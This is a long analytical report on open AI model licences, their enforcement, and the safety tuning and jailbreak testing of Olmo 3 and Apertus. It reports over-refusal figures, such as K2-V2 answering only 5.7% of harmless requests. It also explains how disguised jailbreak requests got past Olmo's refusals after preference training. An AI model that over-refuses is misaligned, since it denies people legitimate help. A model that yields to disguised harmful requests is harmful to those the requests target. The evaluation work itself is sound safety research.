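Many open-source advocates would object to these licences even if every clause were perfectly drafted. The sixth criterion of the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's test for software licences, forbids licences from restricting a program's use in any particular field, such as business or genetic research. The initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, extends this principle to AI by requiring that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. StarCoder fails both tests because of its use restrictions, even though BigCode shares the weights and code freely.

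There are practical reasons for the rule, though it may look like indifference to harm. One is that people disagree about ethics. The reading group's slides summarise the views of Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement. He would oppose a ban on military use, for instance, because he condemns wars of aggression but not fighting back against them. He also argues that a ban on illegal uses adds nothing to the law, and that a software licence will not stop a state that is willing to torture people.

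Use restrictions also make it harder to build software from many parts. If each part came with its own list of forbidden uses, a developer would have to read every list and obey the strictest. Some combinations would be impossible because version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used copyleft licence, does not let anyone add further restrictions. A post on the Open Source Initiative's website, *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, criticises moral and commercial restrictions in otherwise open licences for causing confusion and legal uncertainty.

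The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman also founded, went further in April 2026 and called RAIL licences unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation as arguing that these licences give developers power over users without requiring any of the things users need to control their own computing, such as the training data and source code. The foundation recommends copyleft licences instead, with copyrights held by organisations that can afford to enforce them.

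The point about training data is correct, but it applies equally to permissive licences. A company can release weights under Apache 2.0 and keep the data and training code secret. BigCode put its source code under Apache 2.0 and built a tool for searching StarCoder's training data. Some Slashdot readers pointed out that copyleft licences restrict people too, but copyleft mostly governs how people share a program, whereas RAIL governs what they do with it.

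The RAIL Initiative does not dispute the open-source definition and states in capital letters that its licences are not open source. It still calls them "open" because anyone may reuse, adapt and sell the licensed work outside the restricted uses. It adds that developers who prefer an open-source licence should use one, but that those licences were written for code and fit models and data less well. McDuff and colleagues made a stronger argument in 2024, that some research teams lack the resources to write a custom legal agreement, so without a ready-made licence they often have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. On this view, some RAIL models should be compared with no release rather than with release under an Apache licence.

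The two sides met at the Open Source Initiative's webinar *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, where one suggestion was to call such models "responsible source". Even with a new name, public bodies would still have to decide which kind of licence to prefer. McDuff and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, favours very open models whose licences forbid unethical use. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid, partly because private licence terms can deter honest research and competition.

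The critics are right about the definition, as the RAIL authors have conceded. The restrictions could still be worth the trouble if they changed how people behaved, but to do that they must at least reach the people who use the models.

### How often the restrictions disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), at Queen's University in Canada, tried to measure this in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They started with 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face and searched for their names in Python programs on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. They then analysed the programs to check that each one ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 models. They compared each model's licence with the licence and notice files in each project that used it.

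One study found licence conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence specific to machine learning, such as RAIL or Meta's Llama licence, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects that used such models kept the same category of licence.

Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict whenever a project did not carry forward the model's terms, which does not mean that a third of the projects broke the law. Many programs on GitHub refer to the model by name in a line of code and download its weights from Hugging Face when someone runs them. The programmer has arguably not distributed the model, in which case the flow-down clause would not apply and the programmer could license their own code as they like. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted machine-learning licences. When they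 checked the same links against the European Commission's compatibility rules, designed for ordinary software, they found conflicts in only 3.2%.

The study is more convincing as evidence of what users see. Someone who installs one of these programs finds an MIT or Apache licence and has little reason to suspect that the model inside has its own licence forbidding certain uses. They would have to look up the model's own page to find out. So even where nobody has broken a licence, users may never learn of the restrictions they are supposed to follow.

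A more direct problem arises when people modify a model and upload the result, because they are then distributing a derivative, which has to keep its parent's restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of their derivatives, and found that they tended to change from restrictive licences, including OpenRAIL, Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive and copyleft ones. The researchers suggest that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal enforcement. RedMonk gives the example of models trained using Llama but labelled Apache, and points out that people cannot grant rights they do not have.

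People are careless with permissive licences as well as with RAIL. Jewitt and other members of the team returned to the subject in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), which found that 95.8% of models labelled as permissive lacked the licence text that permissive licences require, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*. Losing the text of an MIT licence may leave the original developer without credit, but if the text of a RAIL licence is lost, the next user may never learn that the developer forbade what they are about to do.

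### Who checks

Even a user who has read the restrictions can ignore them, and the developer will probably not find out. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". A program can scan a company's code and find that it uses StarCoder, but it cannot easily tell whether the company is using StarCoder to write accounting software or malware. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for reporting violations, and techniques such as fingerprinting, which builds a hidden response into a model so that its developer can recognise copies. A fingerprint could help a developer show where a model came from, but not what the user did with it. Universities and small organisations would have particular trouble enforcing the restrictions, since they seldom have staff to look for misuse.

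Large companies have more staff, and many run their models on their own servers, where they can watch what users do. Even so, they reveal little about enforcement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 review by Kevin Klyman at Stanford, draws on a 2023 examination of ten leading developers. All ten published lists of permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The other seven may well have closed accounts without publishing their procedures, so the finding is evidence of secrecy rather than inaction. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the policies work, and a public builder looking for an enforcement method to copy would find few examples.

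Klyman also describes drawbacks to enforcement. Developers may have to monitor users closely, which threatens privacy, or make their models refuse more requests, which makes the models less helpful. Broad prohibitions can also discourage people from testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Another study found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. A company can also quietly negotiate a contract that exempts a customer from a published ban.

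Klyman nevertheless thinks that use restrictions can discourage misuse without enforcement, since most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. They counted licences, clauses and missing terms. Measuring deterrence would require comparing how people use similar models with and without restrictions, which is difficult when people run them on private machines.

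McDuff and colleagues expect that if developers cannot trace violations, some will deliberately make their models perform badly in the areas that worry them.

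## Ai2's Olmo models: Apache 2.0 and safety tuning

In August 2023, Ai2 released its main training dataset under a licence that forbade certain uses. Eight months later it dropped those restrictions and switched to a licence that requires only credit. Ai2 releases its Olmo language models under Apache 2.0, and now tries to limit misuse mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests. It publishes the prompts, answers and test scores, so outsiders can follow this training stage by stage.

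### A private institute with public money

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014. It gained its major public backing in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to OMAI, a project meant to give American scientists fully open models. The chipmaker NVIDIA committed another $77 million. Ai2 leads the project, and four universities take part. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's computing cluster began operating in May 2026. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, and argues that publishing this work saves other laboratories from repeating it.

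Olmo had some public support before that. Ai2's model card on Hugging Face for a 2024 version lists CSC, the Finnish state computing centre that hosts the LUMI supercomputer, among the supporters.

The current main family, Olmo 3, came out in November 2025, before the new cluster was ready. It has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent. Everything after the base model, including the safety tuning, took about nine of those days.

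Ai2 has since released more models, including Olmo Hybrid, which needs less training data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five small base models on 30 November 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. A much larger Olmo may follow, because *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software for the next generation that can handle models approaching a trillion weights. For safety tuning, Olmo 3 is still the best-documented case.

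### A licence graded by risk

In 2022, Ai2 researcher Alvaro Herrasti pitched a "software license for the common good" at an internal hackathon, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*. Ai2 turned the idea into a family of three licences called ImpACT. BigScience had written one set of terms for one model, but under ImpACT a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rated each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determined the terms. A collection of health records can do very different kinds of harm from a collection of public web pages.

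| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it and build on it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on the original | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Pass on something made from it | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |

The conditions included a flow-down clause like BLOOM's. Ai2 also asked anyone who released a derivative to publish a Derivative Impact Report, a short form about how they made it and what it was for.

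Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) forbids using the material for military weapons or surveillance, which BLOOM's licence does not mention. It also bans predictive policing, though its wording is narrower than BigScience's. It allows fully automated decisions if the user takes proper precautions. Like BigScience's licence, it requires users to label machine-generated text "in any context", the duty that had troubled the steganography researcher.

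Ai2 gave more thought to enforcement than BigScience had. A user who broke the restrictions had 30 days to fix the breach. After that, Ai2 could end the licence and post a public notice naming the offender. Contractor and colleagues had proposed such notices, but BigScience had left them out. Ai2 could name an offender without going to court or holding copyright in the material, but it would have to know who the offender was.

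The first release under ImpACT was Dolma, the text collection that Ai2 assembled for training Olmo. *Dolma* (2023) describes it as three trillion words and word pieces, rated medium risk. That rating let researchers train a model on Dolma and publish the model, but not distribute copies of the data. To download the data, researchers entered their name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use on Ai2's *Dolma* page, which then granted access automatically. According to their Hugging Face pages, two smaller datasets carried the low-risk licence: Paloma, which tests how well models predict text from different sources, and AboutMe, a collection of people's descriptions of themselves on their websites.

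The reach of the restrictions was uncertain. Ai2's plain-language summary counts any model trained on its data as a derivative. The legal text of the high-risk licence covers only modified versions of the data and derivative works that American law treats as copyrighted. If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, a company could argue that its model was not a derivative and that the restrictions applied only to the dataset.

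### Why Ai2 dropped it

In April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, an open data licence that requires little more than attribution. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had started using Dolma in unplanned ways, such as working out what data closed models had probably learned from or training multilingual models, and that their feedback persuaded Ai2 that they needed more flexible terms. People who already had a copy could use it under the new licence at once and drop the old restrictions from anything they had made with it.

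Ai2 did not claim that the restrictions had failed, and it gave no example of misuse that they had prevented. It had evidence that they hindered honest researchers, but apparently none of what they achieved. Eight months was probably too short to find out, particularly for a dataset, because someone must train a model on it before most of the uses the licence forbade are possible.

Ai2 had already decided against use restrictions for the model itself. *OLMo*, the paper on the first version, appeared in February 2024, two months before the change to Dolma. It argues that other developers had released comparable models under very permissive licences, so a stricter one "would not remove the overall risk in the field". This is a fair argument for a small model, since anyone put off by Olmo's terms could have downloaded another. But every developer can justify permissive terms by pointing to the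 others' models, and the argument holds only while Olmo is no more useful for causing harm than the models people can already get. Ai2 would have to make that comparison again for a model with near a trillion weights.

### What force the guidelines have

Ai2 licenses Olmo under Apache 2.0 and also refers users to its Responsible Use Guidelines. For people who download Olmo, these guidelines are only a request, because the download does not require accepting them.

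The same guidelines are contractually binding on people who use Olmo through Ai2's website, because Ai2's *Terms of Use* make access to its hosted services subject to them.

Ai2 has also required people to agree to terms before downloading at least one release, WildGuard, a program that detects harmful prompts and answers. In June 2024 a user, Mihaiii, reported in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken* that the page asked people to agree to a document they could not open. Ai2 corrected the link, but until then it would have had trouble holding anyone to the terms.

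### How Ai2 teaches a model to refuse

According to Ai2's model card, an early Olmo model included no "specific safety filter or safety training data". Olmo 3's training includes a good deal of safety data. It starts from the base model and produces two kinds of chat model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which first writes out its reasoning.

Ai2 collects harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and disguised, to cover requests the model should refuse and requests it should help with. For example, the model should refuse to help someone get into a neighbour's email account, even if the person disguises the request by asking for a story in which a hacker explains every step. Such a disguise is called a jailbreak. But the model should help a novelist who wants a tense scene about a stolen password and no instructions.

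Most of these prompts come from two datasets that Ai2 researchers helped build, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. A third, CoCoNot, adds requests that a model should decline or question for other reasons, such as a false assumption in the request. By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, the three datasets supply about 110,000 (5%) of the 2.15 million prompts in the first stage of training for Instruct. The share for Think is 4%.

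Other companies' models write most of the answers that Olmo is trained on. For Think, Ai2 gave the safety prompts to DeepSeek's R1, which produced both the reasoning and the reply. For Instruct, it built on its Olmo 2 collection and replaced answers from OpenAI's older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. Automatic filters then removed about 1% to 2% of the safety examples for Think, for faults such as missing text or mentions of another developer. Ai2 also checked answers for correctness in subjects such as mathematics and code, but it lists no such check for the three safety datasets. If a jailbreak prompt drew a harmful answer from R1, that answer could have stayed in the training data.

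In the first stage, supervised training, the model learns to imitate the written answers. Ai2 mixes the safety examples with mathematics, code and ordinary conversation, and it ran small trials to see how each kind of data affected the model's other abilities. Adding safety data didn't always make the model less capable in these trials. It lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0 in the trial for Instruct, mostly because the model got worse at coding and at following precise instructions, but raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9 in the trial for Think.

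**Preference training** comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, measured against the model's probabilities for both before this stage. The safety datasets supply about 10% of the prompts for Instruct and 6% for Think.

For many of the pairs, Ai2 treated an answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the better one and an answer from a tiny model in the same family as the worse one. For Instruct, Ai2 added pairs that GPT-4.1 had ranked. Preferring the larger model's answer works well for mathematics, where that model is usually right. It is riskier for safety, because a large model fooled by a jailbreak may give more competent help with the harmful request.

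The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. Olmo writes eight answers to each prompt, and a checking program or another language model scores them. Training then favours answers that scored above the group's average. The prompts cover mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

The tests produce tens of thousands of answers, too many to read by hand, so Ai2 judges them with WildGuard, a language model trained to read a prompt and an answer and label whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Some tests use the harmfulness label and others use the refusal label. If Olmo responds to the email request with harmless advice about talking to the neighbour, it passes a test for harmful content but fails one that requires a refusal.

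### The scores

Ettinger and colleagues average the scores from six tests, inverting them where necessary so that higher is always better. The average includes harmless prompts, which a model gains points for answering.

| Model | After supervised training | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
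| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (longer final stage) | | | 83.6 |
| Olmo 2 Instruct 7B | | | 91.1 |
| Olmo 2 Instruct 32B | | | 84.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B, without reasoning | | | 78.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning | | | 81.6 |
| Apertus 8B Instruct | | | 71.1 |
| Apertus 70B Instruct | | | 77.1 |

Both Instruct models score well above Qwen 3 and Apertus on safety, but the smaller one scores below its predecessor. The Think models score much lower, and only Olmo 3.1 Think clearly beats Qwen 3 32B, which scores 69.0 with reasoning switched on.

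Ai2 had some advantage in these comparisons. It created two of the six tests and WildGuard, the judge. It also trained both WildGuard and Olmo on examples from WildGuardMix, so WildGuard may be especially good at recognising Olmo's style of refusal. This advantage does not seem to have decided the ranking. On StrongReject, which uses a different classifier and which Ai2 did not consult during development, the Instruct models, Qwen 3 and Apertus rank in the same order as in the table, at both the small and the large size.

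### Why the score fell during training

The 32B Instruct model's average safety score was highest after the first stage. It fell three points during preference training and then recovered only slightly. Scores on the individual tests changed much more.

| Test | Contents | Supervised | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful requests, mostly undisguised | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
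| DoAnythingNow | 300 harmful requests inside a well-known jailbreak | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts using 13 kinds of jailbreak | 91.3 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| WildJailbreak-Test, harmful | 2,000 disguised harmful requests | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak-Test, harmless | 250 harmless requests in a similar style | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| WildGuard-Test | 749 prompts written to mislead the model | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
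| XSTest | 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe look-alikes | 93.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 |

Preference training made the model better at refusing plain harmful requests but much worse at refusing disguised ones. It also nearly eliminated over-refusal on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Ettinger and colleagues average the harmful and harmless halves of that test, so this improvement partly hid a 32-point drop on the harmful half. The 7B Instruct model showed a smaller change in the same direction, and its refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 80.9% to 69.1% over the whole process.

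Ettinger and colleagues do not explain the fall, but a likely cause is that the preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B. Without reasoning, that model refused only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests and answered 99.3% of the harmless ones. Olmo moved towards both figures after it was trained to prefer Qwen's answers. However, Olmo's HarmBench score rose, even though Qwen's was only 77.3. One possible explanation is that the large Qwen model refused plain harmful requests more often than the tiny one, so those pairs still taught Olmo to refuse, while both models complied with the disguised requests. The final training stage had no prompts chosen for safety, so it could not be relied on to reverse the fall.

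This explanation needs an experimental test, which a university group could run. Ai2 has released the preference data and the model as it stood before this stage, and it used only 16 processors to train the 7B Instruct model on the preference pairs. The group could replace the answers to the safety prompts, repeat the stage and check whether the model still refuses.

The Think models' low scores may have a similar origin, since R1 wrote the safety answers they were trained on. After supervised training, Think 32B refused 17.6% of the disguised harmful requests, and a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 refused 13.7%. Ai2 starts training Instruct from this early version of Think, and one round of supervised training on different answers raises the 32B average from 64.8 to 92.1. That round also leaves out the written reasoning, so the new answers may not be the only cause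 of the increase.

Olmo 3.1 Think's improvement is harder to explain. Ai2 simply extended the final stage from 750 steps to 2,300, and refusals of disguised harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. Some of the general chat prompts came from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 collection that included safety prompts, so the longer run may have rewarded refusals by accident. Ettinger and colleagues discuss the gains in mathematics and instruction-following but not this one. The model also refused nearly 8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from almost none.

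An average can be high despite severe over-refusal, even when it counts harmless prompts. K2-V2, a fully open 70B model from the LLM360 project, scores 88.5, which is higher than any Think model and about the same as Olmo 3.1 Instruct. It refused 99.6% of the disguised harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

### The warning on the model card

On Olmo's model cards, Ai2 warns that users can easily prompt the models to produce harmful content. That warning and the safety score of almost 90 are both accurate. The 32B Instruct model resists 96% of the requests in HarmBench, most of which are undisguised. It fails to refuse about four in ten of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, and a user can keep trying new disguises until one works. The warning is therefore a better guide than the score for a school or company deciding whether to offer Olmo to the public without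 a filter. They can add WildGuard to screen prompts and answers, but the models work just as well without it.

Safety tuning also leaves the model's knowledge in place. Ettinger and colleagues tested the models on 734 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which covers knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The 32B Instruct model scored 61% after supervised training and 67% at the end, compared with about 25% for guessing. The final version therefore has somewhat more potentially dangerous knowledge than the supervised version, which refused most reliably, and anyone who removes its refusals can access that knowledge.

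## Apertus: an open licence with an acceptable use policy

Apertus has the same licence as Olmo, Apache 2.0, but the Swiss universities that built it also asked people to accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the weights. The first version of that policy dealt with who pays if someone sues the universities and who is responsible for personal data that the model may reveal, but it did not forbid any use of the model.

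### Two versions in eleven months

ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released version 1.0 on 2 September 2025. The telecoms company Swisscom (2025), a project partner, announced two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its acceptable use policy names the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership between the two universities, as the developer. The universities founded the institute in 2024 with 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Board for 2025 to 2028, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

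Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, in the same two sizes. It accepts images and audio as well as text, and the team made it by training the 1.0 models further. CSCS (2026) lists organisations that already use Apertus. The Canton of Ticino runs an in-house translation service on it, so that sensitive government documents need not go to a commercial provider. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, has built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

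### Who pays if someone sues

Version 1.0 of the acceptable use policy is dated 1 September 2025 and is three short paragraphs long. Swiss AI, the initiative that publishes the models, includes the full text in *Apertus*, the model card for the smaller chat model. Developers normally use such policies to prohibit dangerous uses, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* explains, but this one contains no prohibitions.

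Its most important clause is an indemnity. Users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the two universities against third-party claims arising from their use of Apertus. Suppose Bajour's tool invented a quotation, the newsroom published it, and the misquoted politician sued ETH Zurich for supplying the model. If Bajour had accepted the policy, it would have to pay for the university's defence and any damages.

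Apache 2.0 already protects developers against claims by users, because it offers the work without a warranty and excludes most liability to them. But it cannot prevent a lawsuit by the politician, who never accepted the licence. The indemnity cannot prevent one either, but it lets the universities recover the cost from the user.

The clause sets no limit on how much a user may have to pay and makes no exception for the universities' own mistakes. If Apertus reproduced a page from a copyrighted book that should never have been in its training data, the author's claim would arguably still arise from the use of the model, and the user would have to cover it. Several commercial providers instead promise to protect their paying customers against copyright claims over a model's output. The universities give Apertus away and earn nothing that could fund such a promise, so it is understandable that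 they pass the risk on to users. Still, a school or small company that accepts this risk knows much less about the training data than the people who assembled it.

### Who answers for personal data

The universities warn in the last paragraph of the policy that Apertus and its training data may contain information about identifiable people. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that, for version 1.0, they used software to search the training text for patterns typical of email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each match with a marker. Names, home addresses and phone numbers do not fit those patterns, so they stayed in unless another filter removed the page. The team did not clean the code and mathematics this way, because too many harmless strings there look like personal data. Swiss AI (2026) confirms in a summary of the training data for version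 1.5 that the team used the same filter.

The team also trained Apertus with the Goldfish objective, which ignores the model's errors on about 2% of the words and word pieces. This leaves gaps in every passage the model trains on, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it strongly suppressed word-for-word recall. But a model can still learn a fact about someone from several articles that phrase it differently.

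The policy makes each user an "independent controller" of personal data. In Swiss and European data protection law, a controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and is responsible for that use. A canton that translates residents' letters on its own computers is the controller of those letters, so in that case the clause only repeats the law. The word "independent" is meant to separate the user's responsibility from the universities', but a contract cannot settle this, because a court would look at who actually made the decisions. The universities decided what to train on, so a person whose details appear in the model's output might have a claim against them as well.

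### The missing output filter

The policy also describes how people could have their personal data removed from the model's output. The institute would collect deletion requests and regularly publish a file of hash values, which users could apply as a filter. A hash is a code that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can calculate the text from the code, so the institute could publish the hashes of names without printing the names. The user's software would hash the words in each answer and delete any that matched. The institute strongly advised users to download and apply the latest file every six months.

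The policy does not specify what the file would contain, but a simple list of hashed names would have had weaknesses. Changing one letter in a name changes its hash completely, so an abbreviated or misspelt name would get through. Anyone with a phone directory could hash every entry and find out who had asked for deletion. The filter would also leave the weights unchanged, so a user who didn't apply it would still have everything the model had learned.

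Swiss AI wrote on the model card, "Currently no output filter is provided," but repeated the advice to apply one every six months. The same notice was still on the 1.0 cards in 2026, including those for *Apertus-70B-2509* and *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509*. The 8B Instruct model had 116,417 downloads in one month.

For version 1.5, the universities replaced the filter with a plan to update the model regularly. On the card for the smaller model, Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, they commit to trying to meet deletion requests by updating their training data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to download the new weights every six months. This is simpler for users, who need no extra software. But removing a page from the training data affects only later training. If the team builds the next version on the old weights, as it did with 1.5, the new model may well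 retain what the old one learned about a person.

Starting from scratch would solve that problem but use much more electricity. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report on version 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) estimate that the main stages of further training used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 5 for the original training of 1.0. The timetable is tight even without retraining from scratch. Nearly eleven months passed between the two versions, and the next weights are due by late January 2027. An organisation that follows the advice will also have to test its software again after every update. BigScience obliged BLOOM's users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, whereas the Swiss universities only recommend it.

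### The gate and the new policy

To download Apertus 1.0, people entered their name, country and affiliation, and ticked a box to accept the terms. The form also recorded their location from their IP address. For version 1.5, they log in to Hugging Face, click "Agree" to accept both Apache 2.0 and a new acceptable use policy, and share their username and email address. Xu and colleagues explain that this records each user's agreement and lets the team contact people running the model when there is an update.

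The gate also covers the versions of 1.5 that the team saved after each stage of training, but apparently not the older models. In 2026 the pages for the 1.0 models show no notice of a gate, and neither does the page for a smaller Swiss AI model, *Apertus-v1.1-4B*. The organisers of Hack Apertus, a series of programming competitions, tell participants that the 1.5 weights are gated and mention no gate for 1.0. New users can apparently now download the older models without accepting the indemnity.

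Xu and colleagues describe how users accept the 1.5 policy, but they do not list any uses that it forbids. They include the policy among their measures against misuse, along with training the model to refuse harmful requests. That description would have fit the 1.0 policy poorly, because it did not treat any use of the model as misuse. They do not claim that the 1.5 arrangements are legally sufficient.

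### Whether the indemnity is an extra restriction

The 1.0 policy prompted a discussion in the *Apertus* thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. One participant welcomed the release and wondered whether it would meet the Open Source AI Definition, then noticed the policy and added a frowning face. A later post said the indemnity might be an additional restriction.

The Apertus indemnity is arguably not a use restriction, because it does not stop anyone from doing anything with the model. Unlike StarCoder's licence, it does not break the open-source rule against restricting fields of use. Apache 2.0 also contains an indemnity. A company that redistributes Apache-licensed software with its own warranty must protect the original developers from claims that result from that warranty.

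But the company can avoid this duty by giving no warranty, while someone who has accepted the Apertus policy can avoid the indemnity only by not using the model. In effect, they agree to pay if something goes wrong in return for using Apertus. The Open Source Definition also requires that the rights attached to a program apply to everyone who receives it, without requiring them to accept a further licence, but people had to accept further terms to download Apertus from its official page.

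The policy's indemnity is better understood as an extra condition, even though it restricts no particular use, because a person had to accept both the policy and the licence to get the weights from the builder. The universities could reply that the policy is a separate contract and leaves the licence unchanged, which is true of the licence's wording but makes little difference to that person. The indemnity is also easy to overlook. The OSAI Index's *Apertus* entry, from September 2025, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, approved by the Open Source Initiative, and does not mention the policy. A school that relied on the index would not learn that it might have to pay the universities' legal costs.

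One participant in the thread thought the duty to process personal data lawfully was redundant, since people have to obey the law anyway, and wondered whether such a term might violate the Open Source Definition. The participant preferred OpenAI's short policy for gpt-oss, in which it asks users to comply with all applicable law, but thought that even this went without saying. Once the duty is in a contract, however, a user who breaks data protection law may also breach an agreement with the universities, which could then sue.

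### Copies from someone else

The most practical argument in the thread was about redistribution. A programmer might accept the policy, download Apertus and upload an unmodified copy under Apache 2.0. According to the forum post, a student who downloads that copy has to comply only with Apache 2.0, though the programmer may still have duties under the policy.

This seems right because the student never accepted the policy, although the indemnity begins "By using the Apertus LLM you agree", which implies that use alone counts as agreement. Unlike BLOOM's licence, the policy has no flow-down clause, so the programmer does not have to show it to anyone.

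If the student's use leads to a claim against ETH Zurich, the programmer probably doesn't have to pay either, because users cover only claims that arise from their own use. The university would then have no indemnity from anyone. The student would still be a controller of any personal data they processed, because that follows from the law rather than the policy. But the student would not see the advice about deletion requests, and the universities would not have their email address to notify them of new weights.

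Copies of this kind soon appeared. Featherless' *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509* (2025), a hosting company's listing, offers a copy uploaded by unsloth, dated one month after the release, and gives its licence simply as Apache 2.0. Another user, jondale, credits Swiss AI in *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509 GGUF*, a compressed version that needs less memory. By contrast, ESmike kept both the gate and the policy in *Apertus 8B 2509 Instruct*, although nothing in the policy required this. Whether the next user sees the terms therefore depends on the uploader.

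The universities could close part of this gap with a flow-down clause of their own. But that would take away a freedom that Apache 2.0 grants, and make it harder to describe Apertus as open source.

### Whom the terms protect

BigScience wrote BLOOM's restrictions to prevent harm to other people, whereas the 1.0 policy for Apertus mainly protects the two universities. This may be partly because ETH Zurich and EPFL are permanent public institutions with substantial budgets, and a victim who cannot find the user responsible might well sue them instead. BigScience had no legal entity that anyone could sue. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list two people from the law firm Vischer among the project's advisers.

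Someone who used Apertus 1.0 to write fake news reports or harass a neighbour would break neither the licence nor the policy. If they uploaded a version of the model made for that purpose, the universities could not ask Hugging Face to remove it for violating their terms, whereas BigScience could do so with a derivative of BLOOM. The indemnity might make a company more careful, because it would bear the cost of a lawsuit. But the indemnity applies only when a third party makes a claim against the universities, and it is worth little against a harasser who has no money or gave a false name to get access to the model.

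In the universities' defence, there was little evidence that a list of forbidden uses would have done more. Nobody is known to have enforced BLOOM's list, and Ai2 had dropped Dolma's. Both universities can sue, so a ban from them would have been more credible than one from BigScience, but they chose not to include one in 2025. The only part of the policy designed to help people outside the agreement was the output filter, which was still unavailable when version 1.5 came out.

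## Apertus: safety tuning and testing before release

The first acceptable use policy for Apertus forbade nothing, so most of the protection against misuse had to come from the model itself. Its developers did not expect refusals to provide much. In the report on version 1.0, Hernández-Cano and colleagues reason that anyone with the weights can train a model's refusals away, so a builder cannot count on them to keep dangerous information out of reach. The team therefore took precautions in the training data first, and wrote that it would "not pursue jailbreak resistance". It left that defence to whoever runs the model, who can screen questions and answers with a separate program. Heavy safety training would also have made the models refuse legitimate requests more often, and the team wanted them to be widely useful.

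The argument about refusals is sound, but it supports removing dangerous knowledge, and the team's filters had other purposes. They removed pages whose owners had opted out, some personal data, and toxic text. To find toxic text, the team trained a classifier for each of nine languages on examples of prejudice, violence and abuse, then dropped the 5% of web pages with the highest scores. This filter would have missed a calm technical description of a poison. The team did not run it on its collections of educational web pages, which it considered already filtered. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe no filter for weapons knowledge like the one EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested.

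The models have therefore learned roughly what others of their size have. On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ai2 also used, the 8B model scored 51.4% in version 1.0 and 53.5% in version 1.5, while the 70B model scored 54.9% and 56.7%. Xu and colleagues did not try to lower these scores, because the test also partly measures general ability. They write that limited capability, more than safety training, is the main defence against malicious use of Apertus.

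### The Swiss AI Charter

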